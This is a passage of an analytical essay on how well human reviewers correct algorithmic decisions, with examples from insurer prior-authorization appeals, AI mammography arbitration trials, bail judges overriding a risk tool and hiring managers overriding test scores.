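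KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by a health policy research organisation, gives the numbers for a full year. Insurers decided 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. Overturned denials were therefore

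11.5% × 80.7% = 9.3%

of all denials. That is about 380,000 reversals, while some 3.6 million denials stood because nobody appealed.

The insurer decides these first appeals. If it upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Insurers upheld 19.3% of appealed denials, so only about 2.2% of all denials reached an outside reviewer.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. Insurers did not have to publish the share of denials appealed, so the 2025 equivalent of the 9.3% is unknown. The fall in the overturn rate from 80.7% to 67% is weak evidence of a trend, because the later analysis covers fewer insurers and its overturn rate leaves out urgent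 requests.

Reasons for not appealing often have little to do with the merits of the case. Many practices lack the staff and time, according to the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, in *Over 80% of prior auth appeals succeed. Why aren't there more?* The article also cites KFF's suggestion that patients may not know they can appeal or may find the process intimidating. According to a research summary from the Scholars Strategy Network, a patient who earns $25,000 a year is 9 percentage points less likely to appeal a coverage denial than one who earns $100,000. Appeals may therefore correct a smaller share of the errors made against poorer patients, even if the reviewer treats every appellant alike.

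None of these figures measures the error rate of AI. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the data do not separate denials that involved it from the rest. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using AI. The causes of wrongful denials in the watchdog's sample included insurers' own clinical criteria, demands for unnecessary documents, staff who overlooked a page and badly programmed claims systems.

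### The denials nobody appealed

The 80.7% overturn rate covers only appealed denials, so it does not show that insurers wrongly refused 3.3 million of the 4.1 million requests they denied. In 2019, insurers also overturned more than 80% of appealed denials, but that year's audit judged only 13.3% of all denials to be wrong.

Both figures can be true because people choose which denials to appeal. At the audit's error rate, 133 of every 1,000 denials are wrong. Suppose 28 of those wrong denials are appealed and overturned, while 7 correct denials are appealed and upheld. The overturn rate is 28 out of 35, or 80%. Of the 965 denials that nobody appealed, 105 (11%) are wrong.

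The 28 in this example also comes from the audit, which estimated that 2.8% of denials were both wrong and reversed within three months. Reversals corrected about 21% of the wrongful denials (343 of 1,631), and most of these reversals followed an appeal. Every appealed wrongful denial in the sample was reversed. The second factor in the identity was therefore close to 100%, and nearly all of the shortfall came from the first, so a more skilled appeals reviewer could have corrected almost no additional wrongful denials.

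Selection is only one reason that overturn rates are high. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, so at an 80% success rate, insurers overturned about 6% of all denials. This is about twice the 2.8% that the auditors found to be both wrong and reversed. The two figures cover different insurers and periods, but part of the gap may come from appeals that supplied documents missing from the original request. An insurer that reverses a denial for this reason did not necessarily make a mistake the first time.

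Insurers may also concede cases that they think they decided correctly. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that a loss before the independent reviewer lowers a plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. An insurer that expects few appeals might find it cheaper to concede them. Automatic outside review could equally make the insurer check its own denials more carefully, and either response would produce a high overturn rate. Large insurers overturned only 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% on the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic outside review.

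KFF also reports the watchdog's newer figures for care after a hospital stay, which show that the overturn rate alone is not very informative. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Overturned, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
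| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The overturn rate for skilled nursing is more than twice that for either of the others, but appeals reverse a similar share of denials in all three rows. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the HHS Office of Inspector General treats the 95% as evidence that insurers initially refused some necessary care and as a reason to worry about the denials that nobody appealed. That inference is sound and justifies sampling the unappealed denials, but it does not show that 95% of them were wrong.

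Even when few people appeal, the appeals can include weaker cases. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that people appealed fewer than 1% of denied payment claims in plans sold on the insurance marketplaces, and that insurers upheld 66% of the denials appealed. Appeals therefore reversed at most about one denial in 300.

### When the last reviewer picks the cases

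In content moderation, a much smaller share of cases reaches the final reviewer. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said in January 2025 that it had been removing millions of items a day, many of them automatically, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Even at one million removals a day, an error rate of one in ten would mean 100,000 mistakes daily.

A user who has appealed to Meta without success can turn to the Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings on individual posts Meta has agreed to follow. In 2023 the Board received roughly 400,000 appeals and issued a little over 50 decisions, or about one for every 8,000 appeals. It chooses cases that are difficult and widely important, so its overturn rate can't be generalized even to the other appeals it receives. A review tier this narrow corrects almost no individual errors itself, so any larger effect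 has to come from changes Meta makes to its rules and systems after a ruling.

### Reviewing everything

Sending every case to the arbiter raises the first factor in the identity to 100% but usually lowers the second. The arbiter in the opening example read 1,000 selected decisions and corrected 36% of all errors. If she reads all 10,000 in the same total time, she has a tenth of the time for each. She will correct more errors than before if she can catch over 36% of them at that speed, which is plausible when many errors are obvious.

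Full review also gives the final reviewer far more chances to reverse correct decisions. If she wrongly reverses 2% of the correct decisions she reads, she creates 16 new errors under selective review and 190 under full review. She would then have to correct at least 355 of the 500 original errors, or 71%, for full review to leave fewer errors overall than selective review.

If doctors spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, the work would take about 683,000 hours, which would occupy roughly 340 doctors full time for a year. If the same doctors had to review all 52.8 million decisions, including approvals, in the same time, they would have 47 seconds for each.

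Arizona has chosen the narrower version. Since July 2026, a medical director has had to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgement before a health plan there refuses a claim or a prior authorisation as medically unnecessary. A reviewer therefore sees wrongful denials of that kind even if the patient doesn't object, but the requirement doesn't cover wrongful approvals.

When volume is high, reviewers who are meant to check every case may in practice choose which ones to examine closely. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, describes reviewers at large insurers who receive thousands of AI recommendations a day, each with a confidence score. They concentrate on the most complex cases, check the lower-risk ones for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records the reviewer's name and the time. Knight was writing for CureIS,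 a healthcare company with a commercial interest in the subject, and gives no data on how common this is. Where it happens, the insurer's records show that a human reviewed every case, but errors the AI made with high confidence get through much as they would if only low-confidence cases went to a reviewer.

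## Arbitration when AI reads mammograms

Breast screening services follow women for years, so researchers can check an arbiter's decisions against who turned out to have cancer. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, did this for 257,671 mammograms from the Region of Southern Denmark. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's result. If they disagreed, the region's most experienced screening radiologist looked at both opinions and decided.

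| | First reader alone | Two readers plus arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 63.7% | 73.9% |
| Specificity | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Cancers flagged, out of 2,041 | 1,301 | 1,509 |

The full process flagged 208 more cancers than the first reader and recalled about 100 fewer women. The arbiter decided only 2.9% of cases, and those decisions recovered the specificity normally lost by adding a second reader.

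The comparison somewhat favours the full process. Women had a biopsy only if the process recalled them, so a cancer that the arbiter wrongly cleared counted as a miss only if it was found within two years. The arbiter was also sometimes the second reader of the same mammogram, and so ruled on a disagreement over her own reading. The figures compare one reader with the whole process, so they don't separate the arbiter's contribution from the second reader's. Separating the two requires results from immediately before and after arbitration.

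### What arbitration removed

Warren and colleagues report those results for two versions of the process. The human arm used the two readers' original opinions from two London screening centres. The AI arm kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader with software made by Google, whose staff were among the co-authors. Of the 50,000 women sampled, 45,602 remained after exclusions, mostly of women whose images the software could not process. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases across the two arms.

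In the study, a woman counted as positive if doctors diagnosed breast cancer within 39 months of her mammogram. Of the 723 positive women, 352 had cancers found at the original screening (*screen-detected*), 136 had cancers found between screening rounds (*interval cancers*), and 235 had cancers found at the next screening three years later (*next-round cancers*). The sensitivities below look low because the original screening had missed, or could not have seen, over half of these cancers.

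| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Screen-detected cancers | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

"Before arbitration" means that at least one reader, human or AI, flagged the woman. No service would recall every woman flagged this way, so these columns show what was available to the arbiters, not how a screening programme would perform without them.

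The software's advantage was in the later cancers. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 70 more positive women than the human arm, but after arbitration it had recalled only about 9 more. The remaining difference in sensitivity, 1.2 percentage points, could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). Replacing the second reader with software therefore did no measurable harm, but it also did not lead to earlier detection, because the arbiters cleared most of the women it could have helped.

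### Was the exchange worth it?

In the AI arm, arbitration prevented about 3,860 false recalls and lost about 117 positives, a ratio of 33 false recalls prevented for each positive lost. In the human arm, it prevented about 2,330 false recalls and lost about 56 positives, a ratio of 42 to 1.

By the override test, the arbiters' overrides in the AI arm were worthwhile as a group if missing a cancer is less than 33 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. If it is 40 times as bad, their overrides were worthwhile in the human arm but not in the AI arm.

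That conclusion depends on treating every lost positive as a cancer that a recall would have found. Only the screen-detected cancers are known to have been findable at the time. Arbitration lost 24 of these in the AI arm and 26 in the human arm. If only these are counted, the exchange is about 161 to 1 in the AI arm and 90 to 1 in the human arm, which makes the AI arm look better than the human arm instead of worse.

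The right figure lies somewhere between these extremes, because some of the later cancers were visible and others were not. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* gives a rough idea of the proportions. Radiologists re-examined the screening images of women in a Swiss programme who later developed interval cancers, and found nothing abnormal in 68.9% of cases. In 13.5% of cases, the programme had investigated further after the original screening but found no cancer. A recall therefore does not guarantee a diagnosis, even in a woman who has cancer or soon will.

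Override accuracy is not much help in judging the London arbiters. About 97% of their overrides in the AI arm were correct, but 93% of all the cases they arbitrated were negative, so a pair who cleared every woman would have been right 93% of the time.

### The correct flags that arbiters rejected

The software had flagged 93 of the 117 positives that arbitration lost in the AI arm. Only the first reader had flagged the other 24. Of the 93, 13 were screen-detected cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers.

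A flag can be right about the woman and wrong about the place. The software draws a box around each suspicious area, and Warren and colleagues compared those boxes with the cancer's actual location, which experts had marked for 84 of the 93 women:

| What the software marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer, and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, plus other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
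| Not the cancer | 36 |

In 36 cases, then, the arbiters correctly saw no cancer in the marked area. They still missed that these women had cancer, but a recall might not have helped if the further tests had concentrated on the wrong area. The 24 women in the first row are the clearest examples of arbiters rejecting a correct flag.

The arbiters were dissatisfied with the software's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. The women in these 93 cases were also more likely to have images from an earlier screening than other women whose cases went to arbitration (75.3% against 50.5%). Arbiters could compare the old and new images, but the software analysed only the new ones. An arbiter who discounted a mark because it hadn't changed in three years would sometimes miss a slow-growing cancer.

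The arbiters also rejected false flags, clearing 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women whom the software had flagged, or 74%. But they were about as likely to reject a correct flag for a cancer that the original screening had missed. On its own, the software flagged 27% of the interval cancers and 29% of the next-round cancers, about 105 women in total. The arbiters cleared 80 of them, or 76%.

This could mean that the images showed nothing a person could recognise, or that the software gave the arbiters too little information. It showed them a box but no score or reason, so a faint suspicion looked the same as a near-certainty. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options, and 12 thought it flagged too many *calcifications*, bright specks of calcium that are often harmless. Warren and colleagues suggest giving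 each box a confidence value, letting the software use earlier images, and telling readers how past cases turned out.

More experience with AI might also change the result. Only one of the 22 arbiters had used AI before. The others had a ten-minute video, 100 training cases and a short pilot. No patient's care depended on the arbiters' decisions, so they may have been more or less willing to clear a woman than they would be in a clinic.

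### The same recall rate from different caseloads

Of the two London centres, centre 1 sent a woman to arbitration only if the readers disagreed, while centre 2 also sent women the readers agreed to recall. Readers at centre 2 flagged more freely, and the specificity of the human arm before arbitration was 88.8% there, against 93.6% at centre 1. After arbitration, it was 96.6% at centre 2 and 96.4% at centre 1.

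The final recall rates were close as well. Readers flagged between about 7% and 14% of women, depending on the centre and the arm, but only 3.7% to 4.3% were recalled after arbitration. Arbiters may have applied the same standard of evidence throughout, in which case most of the additional flagged cases didn't meet it. Or they may have had a sense of how many women a service normally recalls and become stricter as the flags increased. The study's results fit both explanations. If the second is correct, a more sensitive first stage can change which women the service recalls but can hardly increase their number.

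The arbiters' decisions about individual women were less consistent. By definition, the original process had recalled all 352 women with screen-detected cancers. When new pairs of arbiters reviewed the human arm, with the same two readers' opinions available, they cleared 26 of these women, or about 7%. Some of the difference may come from the study conditions, including paperwork that sometimes lacked the location of the suspicious area.

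Because all of these arbiters worked in pairs, the study provides no comparison with a consultant deciding alone.

### Fewer readings, more arbitration

Replacing the second reader halved the number of human screen readings, from 91,204 to 45,602. Arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283, or from 7.6% of women to 11.6%. Most of the increase was at centre 1, where arbitrations rose by 142%. They rose by only 22% at centre 2, which had already been arbitrating every case that a human reader flagged.

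Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI arm saved 40% of reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. On that assumption, the numbers of readings and arbitrations they report imply a saving closer to 34%. There would still be a saving unless an arbitration took about 25 times as long as a reading. The time saved is mainly that of ordinary readers, while arbiters, who in some services are a smaller and more senior group, have more work. The software also couldn't process the mammograms of 8.7% of the women sampled, who would still need two human readers.

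A service can reduce the extra arbitration by raising the score at which the software flags a case, at the risk of missing more cancers. This threshold may need to change over time. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) ran the same version of Google's software at 12 sites without letting it influence care, and found that live images differed enough from the earlier ones to require a new threshold. Without the adjustment, the arbiters' caseload could change unintentionally.

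### Simulated arbiters and real ones

Most studies of AI as a second reader have had no arbiters. Researchers take old records, replace one reader's opinion with the software's, and guess how an arbiter would have settled the disagreements this creates. The results depend largely on how they make that guess.

Elhakim and colleagues simulated the missing decisions by assuming that the arbiter would be as accurate in disputes with the software as the real arbiter had been in disputes between humans. At the more sensitive of two settings, the software flagged 139 of the 562 Danish interval cancers, and the simulated process recalled 130. Real arbiters in London recalled only 12 of the 44 women with interval cancers whom either the software or the first reader had flagged. An arbiter's record in human disputes comes largely from cancers that at least one person could see, so it is a poor guide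 to decisions about cancers that only the software has flagged.

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, made nearly the opposite assumption. They simulated a second AI reader on 275,900 cases from seven sites in Britain and Hungary, with images from four makes of equipment. When no arbiter had originally seen a disputed case, they used the original second reader's opinion, which in those cases always matched the first reader's. A flag raised only by the software could therefore never lead to a recall that the original process hadn't made. In the British data, the simulated process had a sensitivity of 83.9%, against 86.1% for two humans, but the assumption left little room for a higher figure. The simulation is more useful as evidence on human workload, which fell by 30.0% to 44.8% even after the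 additional arbitration.

London's arbiters behaved more like those in the second simulation. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with Google's software and estimated that the service would find 17.7% more cancers. In Warren and colleagues' study, which used the same software with human arbiters, detection rose from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. The populations were not identical, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on forecasts that leave out how arbiters respond to AI.

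### Do panels dismiss AI flags too readily?

Prospective studies use live screening, so a recall leads to real tests. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI tool independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. A flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, breaks down the results by who raised the flag. The last column below divides the number of cancers found by the number of flags.

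| Who flagged the mammogram | Flags | Share recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25.0% | 9.7 |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.3 |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by a radiologist as one flagged only by the AI. Yet cancer was over six times as common among the women recalled after a flag from the AI alone. When there were two flags, panels gave more weight to a second radiologist than to the AI, but cancer was ten times as common among women recalled after flags from the AI and one radiologist as among those recalled after flags from two radiologists. The gap between AI-only and radiologist-only recalls is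 smaller for invasive cancers, at 13% against 3.07%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

These averages don't establish that the panel was prejudiced against the AI. Suppose an AI flags 5 obvious cancers and 95 old scars. A good panel recalls only the 5 women with cancer. Suppose a radiologist flags 100 doubtful cases, each with a 4% chance of cancer, and the panel thinks 4% is enough to justify a recall. It recalls all 100 women and finds about 4 cancers. The panel has applied the same standard to both groups, even though the cancer rate among the women recalled is 100% for the AI's flags and 4% for the radiologist's. To show that the actual panel was too strict with the AI, we would need to know how many cancers were among the AI flags it dismissed.

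The panel dismissed 1,800 AI-only flags. If it had recalled these women at the rate it used for a single radiologist's flags, it would have recalled about 182 more. Six cancers among those 182 women would match the 3.4% yield that the panel accepted from radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the investigators planned to look for missed cancers after allowing time for interval cancers to appear.

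In a German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues added AI as a third reader for 15,356 women. The two human readers and a programme director then discussed each flagged case, and all three could see the AI's result.

| | Two readers | Two readers plus AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to the panel | 1,403 | 2,264 | 861 |
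| Women recalled | 689 | 838 | 149 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 | 10 |

The German panel recalled 17% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, nearly four times the Swedish share. It found 1.2 cancers per 100 of these women, compared with 1.0 in Sweden. The extra recalls seem to have found few extra cancers, which suggests that most of the Swedish dismissals were reasonable. The evidence is weak because the totals are only 10 and 19 cancers and the programmes differed in their software, thresholds and populations.

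The Swedish figures give at least as much reason to worry about how panels treat flags from fellow radiologists. When both radiologists flagged a woman and the AI did not, the panel recalled 360 women to find 9 cancers. If the panel gave too little weight to an AI flag, it probably also gave too little weight to the absence of one. Correcting only the first mistake would increase recalls, but correcting both might not.

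The harm from wrongly dismissing a flag also depends on the type of cancer. In Germany, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a relatively low-risk type. The 13 cancers that the AI missed included four that were *triple-negative*, an aggressive type. If that pattern holds elsewhere, wrongly dismissing a flag that only the AI raised is on average less harmful than wrongly dismissing one that only a human raised. The two kinds of flag should then have different thresholds for dismissal, though nine cancers are too few to set a threshold.

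### Giving the AI's opinion to the reader first

Alternatively, the AI can prompt a reader to reconsider before a case goes to a panel. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of this arrangement that covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The radiologist read the images first. If she found nothing but Vara's software rated the case highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert and marked the area. She could then change her assessment or reject the alert. If either of the two readers considered a case suspicious, it went to a consensus conference.

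Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. Those cases led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of the recalled women had cancer. The conference also discussed 8,032 women whom the software had classed as normal but a radiologist had flagged. It recalled 1,905 of them and found cancer in 20, about 1%.

About 24% of the cases in each group ended in recall, even though the cancer rates among the recalled women were so different. This exaggerates the AI's advantage over radiologists, because it compares the mammograms the software found most suspicious with those it found least suspicious. But it shows that these readers were willing to act on an AI flag that contradicted them. They accepted alerts far more often than the Swedish panel recalled women on an AI-only flag, perhaps because the alerts covered only the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms, and perhaps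 because the reader could reconsider privately before colleagues became involved.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. In PRAIM, unlike in London, the additional detections remained after the consensus stage. However, the radiologists chose which cases to read with the software, and the adjustment may not have removed every effect of that choice. Some of the study's co-authors worked for Vara. Nobody knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because the study did not report later cancers among those women.

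The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard screening, so nobody chose which kind each woman received. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, reports 53,043 women in the AI-supported group and 52,872 in the standard group. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas for them. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

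*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, including the cancers that screening missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The AI-supported process was therefore not appreciably worse on this measure, though the 12% reduction could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

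MASAI is the best evidence that screening with AI and fewer human readings can find more cancers without more false alarms. But it tested the whole process, so it can't show how much the final reviewers helped or hindered. Its radiologists saw the AI's marks while reading the mammograms, whereas London's arbiters considered the AI's reading when it disagreed with a human reader's. The better results in MASAI and PRAIM are consistent with AI helping more during reading than in arbitration, but different software, screening intervals and reference standards could also explain them.

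None of these trials randomly assigned disputed cases to one arbiter or to a panel. The nearest comparison is between two studies that added AI to ordinary double reading. In the German study, Lehnen and colleagues sent mammograms flagged only by the AI to their three-person conference and found ten more cancers than the two readers alone, an increase of 9.5%. They cite an earlier study by Ng and colleagues in which a single radiologist reviewed such mammograms and detection rose by 7%. The difference is not evidence that three people decide these cases better than one, because the studies used different software and screened different women, and the German increase rests on only those ten cancers.

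## When judges, managers and caseworkers overrule an algorithm

When London's arbiters cleared women whom software had flagged, later diagnoses showed how many of those women had cancer. A bail judge's overrides are harder to assess. If a risk tool recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge detains him, she may have *private information* (relevant facts that the tool doesn't use), such as a threat he made to a witness. She may agree with the tool about his risk but think it too high to accept. Or she may be wrong about him. The court's records look the same in all three cases, and we can't tell them apart from her stated reasons, since a mistaken judge can give reasons too.

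Telling these explanations apart requires data on outcomes and a comparison that holds strictness constant. Suppose the tool would release 80 of 100 defendants and the judge releases 70, of whom a smaller share go on to offend. She may only be stricter, since releasing the 70 defendants with the lowest risk scores could give a similar result. Her 70 should therefore be compared with those 70. Suppose the two groups differ by ten people. If four of the ten whom only she released offend, and two of the ten whom only the tool would have released would have offended, her overrides added two offenders without increasing the number of people released.

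### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, made this comparison for 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They defined misconduct as any failure to appear in court or new arrest before the case ended. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct when deciding whom to release.

The city's tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for each kind of misconduct, using facts such as age and criminal record. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants, those with the highest score for a new arrest. A pretrial officer could recommend departing from the tool if a supervisor approved, and did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The judge could overrule them all, and usually decided before the hearing, from a report that also contained facts the tool did not use, such as the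 defendant's address, details of the charge and signs of mental illness.

In the 37,855 cases, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release (roughly 3,800) and 54% of the recommendations to detain (roughly 3,300). The two counts are similar because the tool recommended release far more often. Angelova and colleagues counted defendants who couldn't pay bail as detained, so some of the overrides towards detention may have been unintended.

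Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, which is known as the *selective labels* problem. Angelova and colleagues got around it by using the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random within a given shift and period. If one judge releases almost everyone below a certain score, her results show how that whole group behaves. For defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fitted a line, and read off the value at 100% release. Repeating this for different cut-offs gave the misconduct rate that the tool would have produced at each judge's own release rate.

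About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the rest did better. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. These percentages count judges, not overrides, so a judge who did worse than the tool may have made many good overrides and slightly more bad ones.

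Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of defendants at random. That claim is much less secure. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. They estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, which implies that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved. But if the true rate for everyone is two points higher, which is within the margin of error, the figure for detained defendants rises to about 21%, which would mean that the judges were, on the whole, detaining the riskier people.

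The comparison with the tool held up better. When Angelova and colleagues relied less on the fitted line and used worst and best cases for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. The figure was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, to allow for the possibility that judges cared more about serious crime than about missed court dates. The comparison still doesn't account for every motive. A judge who detained a low-risk defendant for fear of blame would count as a poor predictor even if she had judged his risk correctly.

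### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best 10% reliably. Angelova and colleagues therefore separated the judges who had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool from the rest. On average, the misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the tool's in the first group and 1.5 points below it in the second.

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar risk scores. They also had similar experience, demographics and political affiliations. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, the one background difference that stood out.

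Angelova and colleagues tested whether private information explained the gap by training a model to predict each group's release decisions from only the facts that the tool used. Decisions based on those predictions produced nearly the same misconduct rate for both groups, so the judges were using the tool's facts in much the same way. Departures from the predictions, which presumably reflected private information, improved the stronger judges' results and worsened those of the weaker judges.

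The weaker judges made some identifiable mistakes. They were less willing than the stronger judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release defendants with aggravating factors, which did predict it. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After weaker judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed after such cases.

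In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. They were also more likely to release people with conditions such as drug treatment or supervision, while the weaker judges more often set cash bail. Treatment may prevent misconduct, so some of the stronger judges' advantage could come from helping the defendants they released rather than from predicting their behaviour better.

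The same problem is more serious in *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), which studied parole officers in Georgia who could change the level of supervision that a risk score recommended. When officers chose closer supervision, fewer parolees were arrested again within three years, but there was no significant change when they chose lighter supervision. Closer supervision might have reduced offending by anyone who received it, so the drop in arrests doesn't show that officers had noticed a risk that the score missed.

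The bail study by Angelova and colleagues also does not establish that courts in general should automate release. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial of a different pretrial risk tool. The tool's recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the tool's score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. Such a result depends partly on the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by matching release rates. The courts and tools in the two studies may also differ in quality. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

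### Exceptions in hiring

Employers can judge an override by how long the new worker stays. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training, so turnover was expensive.

The firms introduced an online questionnaire that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The tool was simple by current standards, and the 2018 journal article is now mainly evidence about how managers use discretion. Locations adopted the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it while accounting for differences between locations and periods. Testing lengthened job tenure by just over 25%, even though managers could ignore the result.

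Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each manager made *exceptions*, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Because some managers had more opportunities to make exceptions than others, they divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies. Suppose a manager has five green and five yellow applicants and hires three greens and one yellow. He passed over two greens to hire the yellow, which counts as two exceptions. If he had hired four yellows, he would have passed over five greens for each, making 20 exceptions. His exception rate is therefore 2/20, or 10%.

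The average exception rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time than other managers' hires at the same location. The test also increased tenure less at locations that made more exceptions. The gain was about 26% at a location with an average exception rate and about 9% at one with a rate one standard deviation higher.

A manager might make exceptions because the green applicants that month were unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking at applicants who were passed over but hired later. Greens stayed about 14% longer, and yellows about 12% longer, than the reds hired ahead of them. The difference between greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4% and could be due to chance. Exceptions for red applicants therefore look like mistakes on average, but the evidence against choosing a yellow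 over a green is weaker.

The records did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had refused would wrongly appear to have made an exception. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at groups with enough greens to fill every vacancy. They also found no sign that managers were accepting shorter tenure in return for higher productivity, since output per hour was no better where exceptions were common. These managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they may have had less useful knowledge than a manager choosing her own team.

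### When the score itself was wrong

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving a risk score from 1 to 20 to the call workers who decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. The tool estimated the chance that a child would later be placed outside the home or be reported again. If the placement score was 18 or more, the system labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

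The system sometimes calculated the score from incorrect data, partly because database queries returned zeros instead of the real values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers saw.

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all such calls | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, but the correct score was too low for it | 57% |
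| Score of 11–15, but the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
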